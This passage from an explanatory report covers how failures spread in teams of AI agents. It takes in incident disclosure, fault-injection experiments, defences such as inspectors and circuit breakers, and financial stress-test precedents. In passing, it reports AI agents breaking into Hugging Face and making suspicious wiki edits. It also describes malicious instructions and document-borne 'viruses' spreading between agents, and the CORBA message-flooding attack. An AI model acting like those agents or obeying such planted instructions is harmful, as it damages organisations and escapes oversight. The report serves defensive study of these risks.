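### What the record leaves out

The companies largely decided what the public learned about these cases. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. The wiki episode became public only when outside researchers found it. Reuters, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks and that some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged one. METR's investigation covered a period set by OpenAI that included the last edits on the wiki, but the questions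 concerned only the attack on Hugging Face.

Mowshowitz argues that disclosure of such events must become mandatory. OpenAI says it is working on a framework for when and how to share them. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log all incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated further, preferably by independent researchers. Any of these schemes would need a definition of what to report. The first note on the package server was a polite request for a missing file, and few reporting rules would have covered it.

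Incomplete logs also make it hard to trace how failures spread. DeepMind's researchers ran everything on one platform and could reconstruct the spread to the minute. METR had far more material but found that a small part of the agents' activity was missing from its data. On the open web, sites differ in how long they keep records, so some message boards may have disappeared before anyone looked. Volunteers were still finding more boards a week after the first report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

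All three cases also left obvious signs, such as a crashed server, thousands of strange edits or a list of hard problems that suddenly emptied. An honest error may leave no such sign. If the insurer's researcher agent wrongly records that a policy covers spoiled food, and other agents reuse that record, the insurer sees only a series of approved claims. A monitor that looks for misconduct would flag nothing, because no agent has broken a rule. To trace the error, the insurer would need to know which agent read which record and what it did as a result.

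Tracing is even harder when a failure crosses from one company to another, because each holds only part of the evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the company's agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to a break-in, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same incident separately until they shared their findings.

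## What do tests that break parts on purpose show?

After a real incident, investigators have to work backwards to find out what failed first. Researchers can avoid this by causing the failure themselves. In fault injection, they run a task normally, run it again with one fault added, and compare the results. Yu and colleagues used such pairs of runs to build REPA, their model of how errors spread. Other researchers use them to see whether agents still finish the job, whether anything reveals the fault, and what helps the agents recover.

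### Running the same task twice

To test the claims chain, the insurer could process a set of claims with everything working, then process them again while a small program between the researcher agent and the weather service replaces each of the service's replies with an error. The agents, the model and the claims would stay the same, so the insurer could attribute a consistent difference in the results to the fault.

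Adding the fault-injecting program could also affect the results, so good experiments control for this. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, ran every task without the program, with it present but idle, and with it active. The first two conditions gave similar scores.

Testers also need to check that the fault occurred. If the researcher agent never calls the weather service, the broken service can't affect it, and counting that run as a success would make the chain look tougher than it is. The code for IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* therefore leaves out any task in which the planned fault never took effect.

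Even with these precautions, a single pair of runs can be misleading, because agents behave somewhat randomly. Suppose the claims chain gets each claim right 80% of the time, and testers inject a fault that has no effect. Of the claims that came out right in the clean run, 20% will come out wrong in the run with the fault, and the fault will seem to have caused those errors.

An experiment on delays shows how large this variation can be. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, added a one-second pause to runs of ChatDev, the simulated software company described earlier. They ran each of 30 programming tasks five times per condition. When they delayed a model's response, the runs took 48 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 14 seconds. When they delayed a message between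 two agents, the average increase was 59 seconds and the median was 7 seconds. Which delay looks worse therefore depends on whether the average or the median is used.

The researchers interpret the extra time as a small delay growing as it passes through the team, but much of it may be ordinary variation between runs, because a pause doesn't change the text that agents read. In a simple team of two agents, which had less room to vary, a one-second pause added only 1.1 to 1.3 seconds on average.

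Repeated runs also measure whether an agent works every time, which matters to users. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) reports the chance that all of several attempts at a task succeed. On travel bookings without any faults, one type of agent succeeded in 87.5% of single attempts, but it got both of two attempts right only 75% of the time.

### Where the fault goes and how long it lasts

Testers can inject a fault at almost any point where information passes from one component to another:

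- **Model response:** The agent receives an error, an empty answer or an answer that stops halfway.
- **Message:** A message from one agent to another arrives late, incomplete or not at all.
- **Tool call:** The weather service times out, reports an error or returns the wrong date.
- **Memory:** Part of the agent's record of earlier work disappears.
- **Instructions:** An agent's standing instructions contradict each other, or tell it to trust another agent completely.

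The right response to a fault depends on how long the fault lasts. Iannillo and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A permanent fault recurs on every call until someone repairs it, a transient one soon disappears without a repair, and an intermittent one comes and goes. If the weather service drops a single request, the researcher agent should try again. If the insurer's password for the service has expired, retrying wastes time, and the agent should find another source or pass the claim to a person. The agent sees the same error message in both cases, at least at first.

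### Four measures of resilience

Suppose the chain handles 100 claims correctly in clean runs. Testers then repeat those claims while the weather service returns wrong data. The agents notice a problem with 40 claims and get 30 of them right. They notice nothing wrong with the other 60, and get 40 of those right and 20 wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clean performance retained | 70 claims still right, out of 100 | 70% |
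| Silent-failure rate | 20 unnoticed failures, out of 30 failures | 67% |
| Recovery rate | 30 claims put right, out of 40 with a noticed problem | 75% |
| Time to recover | Service repaired at 10:20, normal accuracy again at 11:05 | 45 minutes |

The second and third measures depend heavily on what the testers divide by. The same 20 silent failures are 67% of the failures but only 20% of the claims. The recovery rate is also easy to misread. If the agents had noticed only five problems and fixed all five, their recovery rate would be 100%, even though they had missed almost all the problems.

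Recovery can take much longer than the fault itself. In the example, claims keep going wrong for 45 minutes after the repair because the agents saved some of the bad weather data. Most experiments can't measure this delay because they score one task at a time. ReliabilityBench measures something related, the number of extra tool calls an agent makes after a fault. In *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, AWS advises its customers to write down an acceptable recovery time and performance loss for each scenario, and to run such tests at least once a month.

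### Agents with broken tools

Iannillo and colleagues wanted the faults they introduced to resemble those that developers report. They collected discussions from 1,774 public MCP projects and had a language model classify 57,240 of the discussions by whether they described a failure, what kind it was and how long it lasted. About 14,000 described a failure that the researchers could reproduce in their tests. Of these failures, 91% were permanent, and the most common kind was a tool that returned an error message every time.

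The experiment consisted of 1,350 runs. It covered every combination of 25 tasks, two model sizes, three agent frameworks and three conditions (no injecting program, an idle one and an active one), with three runs of each. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 10.

With faults, the average score for completing the task fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. The share of runs that the agents finished fell much less, from between 95% and 100% without faults to between 88% and 97% with them, depending on the model and framework. An insurer that monitored only whether its agents finished would have seen a small dip and missed the larger drop in quality.

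The average hides large differences between tasks. Scores fell by 97% on a task about current trends in video games, which needed live data, but by only 19% on one about converting units, which the model could do from memory.

The faults were also harsher than the word "realistic" suggests. In most runs, the program picked one permanent fault at the first tool call and applied it to every later call, whichever tool the agent tried. If the fault was an error message, the agent had no working tool for the rest of the task. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an agent loses all its tools, rather than just one weather service.

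This limits what the study can show about larger models. The researchers compared gpt-oss-20B with gpt-oss-120B, which is about six times its size, and found no evidence that the larger model tolerated faults better. The larger model kept about the same share of its score without faults. It completed slightly fewer of the runs that had faults, 91.1% compared with 95.6%, but the gap could be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for either model. Both are open-weight models from the same family. Even a far more capable model could not have looked up live data without a working tool.

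The framework may have made more difference. Agents built with LangChain lost the least, and those built with the other two lost almost a point more. Frameworks differ in how they present a tool's error to the model and in what the agent does next. Agents in one framework usually switched to another tool after a failure, while those in the other two more often stopped using tools and answered with the information they had. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, partly because agents in one framework made many more tool calls and so encountered more faults.

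The scoring did not always reward the behaviour an insurer would want. One agent scored zero after telling its user that it could not reach the map tool and offering to try another approach. Another converted units from memory instead of calling a tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. In the claims chain, an agent that reports that the weather service is down has failed safely, while one that answers from memory may cause a wrong payment. A drop from 8.08 to 3.23 therefore reflects both harmful answers and honest admissions that the agent could not do the work.

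### Messages that get lost or lose their meaning

In the MCP experiment, each agent worked alone. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, instead broke the communication inside small teams. They describe seven kinds of fault a receiving agent might encounter: messages that are late, missing, changed in meaning, incomplete, repeated, out of date or in the wrong format.

The study ran more than 29,000 tests on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. It used three models and three arrangements of agents. In the sequential arrangement, work passes from a planner to a worker, then to a verifier, and then to a final decision-maker. In the hierarchical one, a supervisor gives the task to a worker and checks the result. The flat one is like the sequential one, except that the worker also sends its evidence straight to the decision-maker.

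About 80% of the 15,882 faults that took effect ended in a failed task. Whether a team still completed its task depended on which message the fault hit. The table shows how often teams using DeepSeek V4 Flash completed website administration tasks after one kind of message failed to arrive.

| Arrangement | Request to the worker lost | Tool result lost | Worker's evidence lost on the way to the next agent |
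|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

The last stage looks by far the most dangerous, but only in two of the three arrangements. The researchers examined 110 sequential and hierarchical runs to find out why. When a tool result disappeared, the worker was often still browsing the website and could look again. It got another copy of the data in 82 runs, 74 of which succeeded, while the 28 runs without a later copy all failed. The worker had stopped browsing by the time it handed over its evidence, so no agent went back for what was lost at that point.

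The most damaging stage to break varied with the kind of task. In software repair, for example, every run failed when the request or the tool result was lost, because the agents had no later step where they could get the information again. For each message in the claims chain, it therefore matters whether a later agent could still get the same information. If the decision agent can see the customer's form, it can still work when the reader's output is lost.

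Across all the faults, flat teams completed 53% of their tasks, compared with about 3% for the other two arrangements. Much of this gap comes from the test's design. The worker sent its second copy before the fault took effect, so one good copy was certain to arrive in most tests of the last stage. When the researchers let the fault reach every route in a smaller experiment, all 18 flat runs failed. The 53% therefore measures the value of a second route that the fault cannot reach, and a flat team without one would probably do no better than the other two arrangements.

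### Failures without a warning

Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the fault triggers no immediate rejection or stop and the task later fails. This definition covers more than cases where a system reports success with a wrong result. The researchers had complete detection records for 8,335 failures, about two-thirds of the total, and 20.7% of these were silent.

The rate of silent failures depended almost entirely on whether the faulty message still looked normal. When part of a message was missing but the rest was readable, 76% of the failures were silent, compared with 26% when the content had changed. When the worker's evidence never arrived, none were silent, because the next agent was waiting for it.

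Some of these silent failures would not look like failures to a customer. The researchers counted a task as successful only if the right evidence supported the answer. In one example, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence, and the final answer was still correct. An insurer might accept that result on one claim, but it would not want to pay claims regularly without proof of a storm.

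The second route did little to reduce silent failures. Flat teams failed far less often overall, but about 17% of their runs still ended in silent failure, roughly the same share as in sequential teams, so more than half of their failures were silent.

Other tests also find that agents cope worse with bad data than with obvious errors. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent set-ups passed about nine tests in ten when a tool failed outright, but only about half when it returned poor data. In the MCP experiment, agents kept using tools that returned wrong content. Runs with that fault averaged 7.5 faulty calls, compared with 4.2 when the tool reported an error.

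Lost and incomplete messages also need different repairs. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, resending a request rescued every run in which the request had been lost, but did little when a message was missing evidence. Checking the evidence and fetching it again rescued those runs. Forwarding the bad message again did not help, since the copy contained the same error.

### MAS-FIRE, AgentChaos and ReliabilityBench

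Three other test suites cover a wider range of faults. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents that write programs, answer questions about tables or shop online. AgentChaos, a tool by Gou Tan and colleagues, changes the responses that agents receive from their model, so it works with most agent software without changing the agents. ReliabilityBench tests single agents on tasks such as scheduling and customer support.

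| Test suite | What it breaks | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| *MAS-FIRE* | Instructions, plans, memory, reasoning, tool calls and message routing, with 15 types of fault | Share of clean successes retained; how often agents respond to a fault and repair it |
| AgentChaos | Model responses, with 65 combinations of fault, duration and position | Percentage points lost in the success rate |
| *ReliabilityBench* | Tool results, and separately the wording of the task | Success over repeated runs; recovery after a fault |

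MAS-FIRE shows that the damage depends heavily on the type of fault. MetaGPT, the programming team, kept more than 93% of its successes when messages were duplicated, sent in circles or delivered to the wrong agents, because ordinary program code filtered out the unwanted messages before any agent read them. Communication faults usually ruined the task in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but those faults removed or altered information that the team needed, while the ones in MAS-FIRE only added unwanted messages.

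The most damaging faults in MAS-FIRE were in the agents' instructions. When the researchers told MetaGPT's agents to trust one another's work completely and then introduced errors, the team completed none of the tasks it had completed before. Table-Critic, the table-reading team, has an agent that judges each answer and can send it back for correction. With the same fault, the team still completed 71% of its earlier tasks when it ran on DeepSeek-V3, but only 6% on GPT-5. GPT-5 followed the instruction to trust, while the weaker model often ignored it and checked the work anyway.

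GPT-5, the stronger model, did better than DeepSeek-V3 when the correct information was still available. MetaGPT's agents share a pool of messages, so an agent can compare a false statement with the original task. After the researchers planted false statements, the team retained 45% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. Zhou and colleagues found that changing the model fixed at most 4.5% of failed runs, but many of the faults they introduced removed the correct information entirely, so a better model couldn't recover it.

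MAS-FIRE reports that when given faulty plans, Table-Critic retained at least 89% of its successes, while MetaGPT retained as little as 44%. It attributes the difference to Table-Critic's use of a checking loop rather than a fixed sequence like MetaGPT's. However, Table-Critic was answering questions about tables and MetaGPT was writing programs, so the tasks could explain part of the difference.

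AgentChaos avoids this problem by giving four different teams the same tasks. On a set of programming problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, success fell by an average of 49 percentage points for MapCoder, a five-agent pipeline, and by 18 to 24 points for the other three teams. MapCoder also had by far the largest drop with three other models, which is good evidence that its design is fragile. The order of the other three teams varied by model. EvoMAC, for instance, had the smallest drop with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but the second largest with GPT-5.2. The project's own figures therefore contradict the statement on its website that all four models produced the same ranking of teams.

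AgentChaos also found that the most damaging single type of fault was a response that stopped partway through. Only 4.3% of these cut-off responses were diagnosed correctly afterwards. A developer who saw the failed result would probably blame the model.

ReliabilityBench's fault tests compared a simple agent with one that also reflects on its failures before trying again. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and the reflective one from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta suggests that reflection may amplify the effect of a fault, but with so few faults, a gap this size could easily be chance. The best-known result from ReliabilityBench, a fall in success from 96.9% to 88.1%, comes from rewording the tasks rather than breaking tools.

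### How realistic are the faults?

Most of these faults are artificial, and some are cruder than real ones. To simulate a wrong answer from a tool, the MCP experiment replaced about a third of the answer's words with random ones. A real weather service is more likely to return a readable report for the wrong town, which would be harder for an agent to notice. MAS-FIRE comes closer to this by having a language model write plausible errors.

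Even faults based on real reports can give a distorted picture. People rarely report a glitch that disappears after a second, so passing faults are probably much more common in practice than in the MCP data. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred in that experiment were transient or intermittent, so it barely tested the most common kind of fault, which an agent can often get past by trying again.

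Results also depend on how a test is scored. ReliabilityBench checks the final state of a database, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed booking. In MAS-FIRE, GPT-5 read the logs and labelled how the agents responded to each fault. Its labels agreed closely with those of human reviewers, but the categories can mislead, because a "response" does not mean that an agent noticed anything wrong. MAS-FIRE reports that its teams responded to the instruction to trust one another in 100% of cases, including the two teams that then completed no tasks.

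MAS-FIRE also ran each task only once per condition. Without faults, its online shopping team succeeded on 38% of tasks, even with GPT-5. Some of those successes were probably lucky, and the team would have failed the same tasks in a second run without faults. The scores for that team therefore exaggerate the damage from faults by an unknown amount.

Another reason for caution is that none of the five studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and ReliabilityBench used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now very old. Newer models may recover more often when they can get the right information, but they may also follow a faulty instruction more closely, as GPT-5 did.

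Nearly all the experiments inject one kind of fault at a time, but a storm could overload the weather service and fill the claims queue on the same day. Testing combinations requires many more runs, since the 15 fault types in MAS-FIRE would make 105 pairs. AgentChaos combined some faults, and MapCoder's success rate then fell by as much as 86 points. But those combinations changed the same model response in two ways, so they don't show what happens when two separate components fail together.

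The teams were also small, with at most five agents in AgentChaos and two to four in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. A fault in such a team can ruin one task, but it can spread to only a few other agents. The experiments also score each task separately, so they would not detect a wrong payment that entered the insurer's claims history and misled a fraud-checking agent the following week.

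## What limits the spread of a failure, and at what cost?

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, teams usually survived a fault if a later agent could get the right information from another source. Engineers can build in this kind of protection. Safeguards act before a component accepts an input, while agents exchange messages, or after someone finds the damage. Most have drawbacks, such as slower work or agents that refuse reasonable requests.

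### Before a component accepts an input

The simplest safeguard is to grant only the permissions a job requires. If the insurer's payment tool blocks any unsupervised payment above 500 dollars, the reader's missing decimal point cannot cost the insurer 25,000 dollars, whatever the other agents conclude. The limit works against both faults and compromises because it doesn't depend on detecting either. But a customer with a valid claim for 600 dollars has to wait for a person to approve it, and the limit doesn't stop a false claim for 400.

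In *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*, Velida describes several such limits in a hobby project, an agent that answers questions about personal health data. The agent has database credentials that work for only one account, cannot add tools while it runs, and cannot make a query that covers more than 365 days. A gateway that runs outside the agent caps its calls at 100 a minute, so the cap holds even if something has misled the model.

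A second kind of check accepts or rejects an instruction based on its source. For example, the customer's request can start a claim, but a sentence inside an uploaded document can't. The memory screen in *Share-Borne AI Virus* was a check of this kind, and signatures and lockfiles do a similar job for software. But these checks don't show whether a statement is true. The wrong figure in the insurance example would pass because it comes from the insurer's own reader agent.

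### Agents that challenge or inspect messages

Some agent has to question that figure to catch it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues measured how much this helps in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024, presented at ICML 2025). They tested six agent teams on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging texts. In each test they made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by altering its messages after it wrote them.

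| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | All agents talk in both directions, with no leader | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | One agent directs or judges others, which also talk to one another | 5.5% |

The order was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both kinds of fault. The exact losses are less certain, since the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical teams.

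This ranking seems to conflict with the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose hierarchical teams completed only about 3% of their tasks under faults, probably because the two studies use "hierarchical" for different designs. In the teams that Huang and colleagues tested, the top agent saw several answers to the same question, and only one came from the faulty agent. Zhou's supervisor had a single worker and nothing to compare that worker's evidence with. Having a second independent answer therefore seems to matter more than having a supervisor.

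The main experiment also never made the top agent faulty. In a smaller programming test, a faulty agent that assigned work did more harm than a faulty agent that carried it out. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder.

Huang and colleagues then tried two defences. The Challenger adds a line to every agent's instructions allowing the agent to dispute what it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects mistakes before passing it on. The table shows the percentage of 164 programming problems solved by Self-collaboration, a linear team of three agents.

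| Defence | No faults | Faulty instructions | Altered messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Together, the two defences recovered 96.4% of the loss from faulty instructions and 93% of the loss from altered messages. They barely reduced accuracy. In runs without faults, the Challenger alone lowered the score by 1.6 points, or fewer than three problems. The scores don't include the cost of running the Inspector, which has to read everything the agents write.

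Programming is also a favourable case, because code either works or it doesn't. In translation and text evaluation, the other agents often overlooked errors. When the researchers planted an obvious error, it sometimes even helped, because another agent asked for a correction and the faulty agent also repaired an older mistake.

### Newer tests on longer tasks

Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, tested the combination of Challenger and Inspector again, using GPT-4.1-mini and longer jobs. They compared it with EvoMAC, a programming team with no special recovery layer, and with their own system, MA-Mesh. These are the percentages of tasks completed when the teams built programs with a graphical interface:

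| System | No faults | Corrupted outputs | Agents shut down | All fault types together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger and Inspector | 68% | 47% | 4% | 2% |
| EvoMAC | 73% | 64% | 48% | 24% |
| MA-Mesh | 75% | 68% | 71% | 66% |

An inspector that corrects bad messages has nothing to correct when an agent has stopped. The combination identified 86% of the agents whose outputs were corrupted but only 24% of those that had shut down. MA-Mesh sets a deadline for each agent, which let it find all of those that had shut down. If an agent misses its deadline, or its work repeatedly fails other agents' checks, MA-Mesh replaces it with a new agent that has revised instructions.

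The near-complete recovery in the earlier study doesn't carry over to harder work. When teams with the Challenger and Inspector built web applications, they completed 45% of tasks when there were no faults and 14% when outputs were corrupted. EvoMAC's results show that a team can withstand many faults without a dedicated defence. The strong figures for MA-Mesh come from its developers, who also chose the faults used to test it.

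### When defences make agents less cooperative

Failures can also start with malicious messages, and warning agents about these can have worse side effects than guarding against honest mistakes. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a team in which an attacker controlled one agent and malicious instructions spread from it over several hops. It tested two versions of a general safety instruction and two "vaccines", which gave agents false memories of having handled malicious requests safely.

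Without a defence, the team's robustness score was 76.7%. The defences raised it to between 83% and 90%. With safety instructions, the cooperation score fell from 87% to between 52% and 61%, a loss that Peigné and colleagues call a security tax. The vaccines left the cooperation score unchanged.

This is a reason to read other results on warnings with care. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning made agents almost immune to self-spreading ideas, but an agent that distrusts all unusual messages would also be immune. In the claims chain, such an agent might ignore a colleague's correct report that the weather service had confused two towns.

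Restricting what agents can see has a less predictable effect. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compared teams of agents with and without shared memory. In one set of tests, where all agents could talk to one another, sharing memory raised success on harmless tasks from 81.0% to 97.6%. On computer desktop tasks, it also raised the rate of harmful behaviour from 35% to 45% with Llama 70B and from 37% to 41% with Qwen3-VL, but lowered it from 3% to 1% with GPT-5.4. The paper suggests that a shared record helps a well-trained model detect a harmful pattern but gives a weaker one more material to act on.

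### How much contact is enough, and how much is too much?

Niu and colleagues express the trade-off between accuracy and spread as a condition on *k*, the number of neighbours each agent has:

*k*★ ≤ *k* < 1 / (*q* × *τ*)

On the left, *k*★ is the smallest number of neighbours that lets a majority vote reach a chosen accuracy. On the right, *q* is the chance that an agent exposed to a false claim adopts it and passes it on, and *τ* (tau) is the amount of exposure that one link carries before the sender corrects itself. Since the reproduction number, R, is *q* × *τ* × *k*, the right-hand side means that R must stay below 1. Agents need enough neighbours to outvote a mistake, but few enough that each agent spreading the mistake persuades fewer than one other on average.

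In the researchers' example of 32 agents, the vote needs 16 neighbours to reach its 90% target, and *τ* is 0.12.

| Chance of adoption, *q* | Upper limit, 1 / (*q* × *τ*) | Numbers of neighbours that work |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 50 | 16 to 31, the most that 32 agents can have |
| 1/3 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 12.5 | None |

Other safeguards can help without removing links. Agents can lower *q* by checking a claim before repeating it, or lower *τ* by correcting themselves sooner. In the formula, halving either one doubles the upper limit.

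Staying below the limit reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In simulations with *q* at 1/3, the false claim reached at least seven of the 32 agents in 4.6% of runs when each agent had 16 neighbours (R = 0.64), and in 19.6% of runs when each had 30 (R = 1.2). The upper limit applies only if each extra link adds exposure.

The experiment with six copies of grok-4.3 tested only the right-hand side of the condition. In the 12 tasks followed to the end, the false claim reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two contacts and 33% when each had four. A fifth contact made no difference. The accuracy requirement on the left is only a calculation, and it assumes that agents make mistakes independently. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, about the level found between leading models, any number of neighbours would be worth at most 2.5 independent ones. Even three independent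 agents that are each right 65% of the time are right only 72% of the time by majority vote, so no number of neighbours would meet the 90% target at that correlation.

Removing links can also lose correct information. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tracked whether marked items of information survived as agents passed them on. Where two branches of work merged, the combined answer often lacked items that came from only one branch. The arrangement of the agents mattered about as much as the choice of model.

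### Automatic cut-offs

A circuit breaker is software that stops calls to a component after repeated errors. Velida uses a standard one, which works together with limits on waiting and retrying:

1. The software abandons an attempt after 10 seconds and tries again up to three times, waiting longer each time.
2. It gives up on the whole request after 30 seconds.
3. If at least 10% of calls fail within a 30-second window, the breaker opens and further calls fail at once.
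4. The agent receives a short message that the data is unavailable, which it can pass on to the user.

Without these limits, the agent may keep retrying, and every retry sends the whole conversation to the model again. In a hypothetical scenario, Velida estimates that an overloaded database could lead to 50 tool calls and about two dollars in model fees, compared with one cent if a circuit breaker stops the calls after three failures. If thousands of agents shared the database, the breaker's bigger benefit would probably be giving the database time to recover.

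This kind of cut-off responds to errors that software can count, so it would miss silent failures, such as those caused by incomplete but readable messages. Message limits can stop some harm that content filters miss. Wu and colleagues describe CORBA, an attack in which harmless-looking instructions keep agents passing messages until they can do no useful work. A message limit would end the exchange without having to detect the attack, but it would also interrupt a long, productive discussion.

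### Quarantine and clean restoration

Once staff discover a failure, they can quarantine the affected agent by blocking its messages, withdrawing its credentials and holding back its recent work. They can then restore it from a clean copy. Recovery can be quick if the agent has only crashed. In *PANDA* (2026), a design for teams of agents without a central controller, each agent keeps a copy of the work it hands over until the next agent confirms receipt. If the next agent crashes, a replacement can start from that copy.

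A compromise is harder to undo because the backup may be contaminated too. Suppose a harmful document entered the researcher agent's memory on Monday and the insurer notices on Thursday. Wednesday's backup also contains the harmful content, and restoring Sunday's clean backup would erase several days of valid notes about other customers.

Even a perfectly restored agent may be affected again. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* were linked only through documents, so there was no connection to cut, and the contaminated files stayed in circulation. At the 69% adoption rate measured for GPT-5.6 Luna, a restored assistant that opens two contaminated files has about a 90% chance of being affected again, assuming the risk from each reading is independent.

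The insurer therefore has to find what the agent wrote since Monday, who received it, and what they wrote as a result. It also has to look for wrong payments, which restoring the agent's memory will not reverse. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* notes that shared memory makes such a rollback much harder than for a single agent. Some of the documents may also be with a builder or another insurer. As Reid and colleagues point out, the controls one organisation can apply alone stop at its own boundary, so the insurer can warn the builder but cannot clean the builder's files.

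### OWASP's advice beside the evidence

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, included cascading failures in its December 2025 list of the ten main risks for AI agents (OWASP, 2025). More than 100 experts and practitioners contributed to the list. According to SC Media, the warning signs of cascading failures in the list include rapid spread, spread from one customer's systems to another's, and feedback loops that repeat unsafe actions.

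Velida quotes the ten recommendations on cascades. Experiments by Huang, Lee, Zhou, Wu and their colleagues tested some of these measures, at least in part.

| OWASP's recommendation | Tested in those experiments? |
|---|---|
| Assume that models, tools and outside services will fail | Yes. Lee and colleagues replaced agents that had shut down, and Zhou and colleagues resent lost requests |
| Isolate agents and give them minimal access | In part. Wu and colleagues found that one testing platform blocked transfers between containers and another did not |
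| Issue short-lived credentials for one task | No |
| Have a separate policy engine approve actions | No |
| Check outputs, with human review when the risk is high | In part. Huang and colleagues tested checks by agents, not by people |
| Limit the rate of actions and pause when something looks unusual | No |
| Use quotas and circuit breakers | No |
| Watch for gradual changes in behaviour | No |
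| Replay recorded actions in an isolated copy before loosening a policy | No |
| Keep tamper-evident logs of messages and decisions | No |

An untested recommendation can still be sound. A payment limit works by simple arithmetic, and METR could not have traced the attack on Hugging Face without records of what the agents did. But most of the safeguards on the list lack measurements of how much they reduce the spread of failures between agents and how much useful work they block.

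The recommended replay test would provide some of that evidence. OWASP advises companies to rerun the past week's agent actions in a copy of their system, and to allow a wider policy only if the damage stays within a preset limit. Velida already stores the conversations needed for this test but has not built it, because running a second copy of the system would cost too much for a hobby project.

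## What would a stress test of a whole agent ecosystem need?

The replay test that OWASP recommends covers one company's agents, and no organisation appears to have published a stress test of a whole agent ecosystem. Other fields offer precedents. Central banks have studied how a shock spreads through financial markets, large European financial firms must let testers attack their live systems, and some internet companies deliberately cause failures in their own services.

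### The Bank of England's two-round market shock

Most stress tests in finance examine one firm, or one kind of firm, at a time. They show whether a bank would survive a shock, but not how its reaction would affect everyone else. In June 2023, the Bank of England, supported by the UK's financial and pensions regulators, launched a system-wide exploratory scenario to study those reactions. The Bank of England (2024) describes it as the first exercise of its kind in the world. Around 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds.

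The Bank of England invented a ten-day crisis in which geopolitical tensions suddenly rise, a mid-sized hedge fund defaults, and the yield on UK government bonds goes up by 1.15 percentage points. Firms received a day-by-day account of the crisis, including how about 40 prices and other market figures moved. The largest movements were close to the worst on record, and they happened at the same time. The exercise ran in two rounds, the first in November 2023 and the second in the months after June 2024, according to the Bank's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page.

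1. Each firm worked out what the crisis would do to it and reported how it would respond, and why.
2. The Bank added up the responses, estimated what firms outside the exercise would do, and compared what the participants expected of one another.
3. It then made the scenario worse to reflect the firms' combined reactions. For example, it increased the fall in corporate bond prices and made borrowing harder.
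4. The firms said what they would do under the new conditions.

The results described the whole system rather than passing or failing individual firms, and some of the most useful concerned mismatched expectations. Many funds and other non-banks planned to raise cash through repo, a form of short-term borrowing secured on bonds. Banks had the capacity to lend more but generally said they wouldn't. A fund that tested only itself might have counted on a loan that its bank did not intend to make. Firms also planned to sell corporate bonds so quickly that the market for them would seize up, although the government bond market would cope.

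The Bank set out the exercise's main weaknesses. The sample leaned towards large firms, and two weeks was too short to show how banks would cope with customers who stopped repaying loans. The results also depended on the starting date, 31 October 2023. Hedge funds were net lenders in the government bond repo market on that day, but had become large borrowers by the time the report came out.

### Staged attacks on live financial systems

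The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires the more important banks, insurers and other financial firms to undergo a staged attack at least once every three years. The lawmakers built on TIBER-EU, a testing framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018. The formal name is threat-led penetration testing, because the testers copy the attackers most likely to threaten that particular firm. A test has four main stages:

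1. The firm chooses the critical functions to test, such as payments, and the authority approves the choice.
2. Specialists study who might attack the firm and how.
3. Testers imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, and it can call a halt.
4. Testers and defenders go through what happened together. The firm gives the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs, and the authority certifies that the test followed the rules.

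The results include how far the testers got, whether anyone noticed them and how well the firm responded. Firms keep the details of individual tests confidential, but the public can read about the Bank of England's exercise.

The law also allows a pooled test, in which several financial firms that rely on the same technology supplier test it together. Of the three precedents, this comes closest to testing a shared dependency directly. But most tests still cover a single firm, and a firm's systems can change a lot in three years. Other common complaints are the cost, the shortage of qualified testers and the risk of disrupting live services.

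### Netflix's deliberate failures

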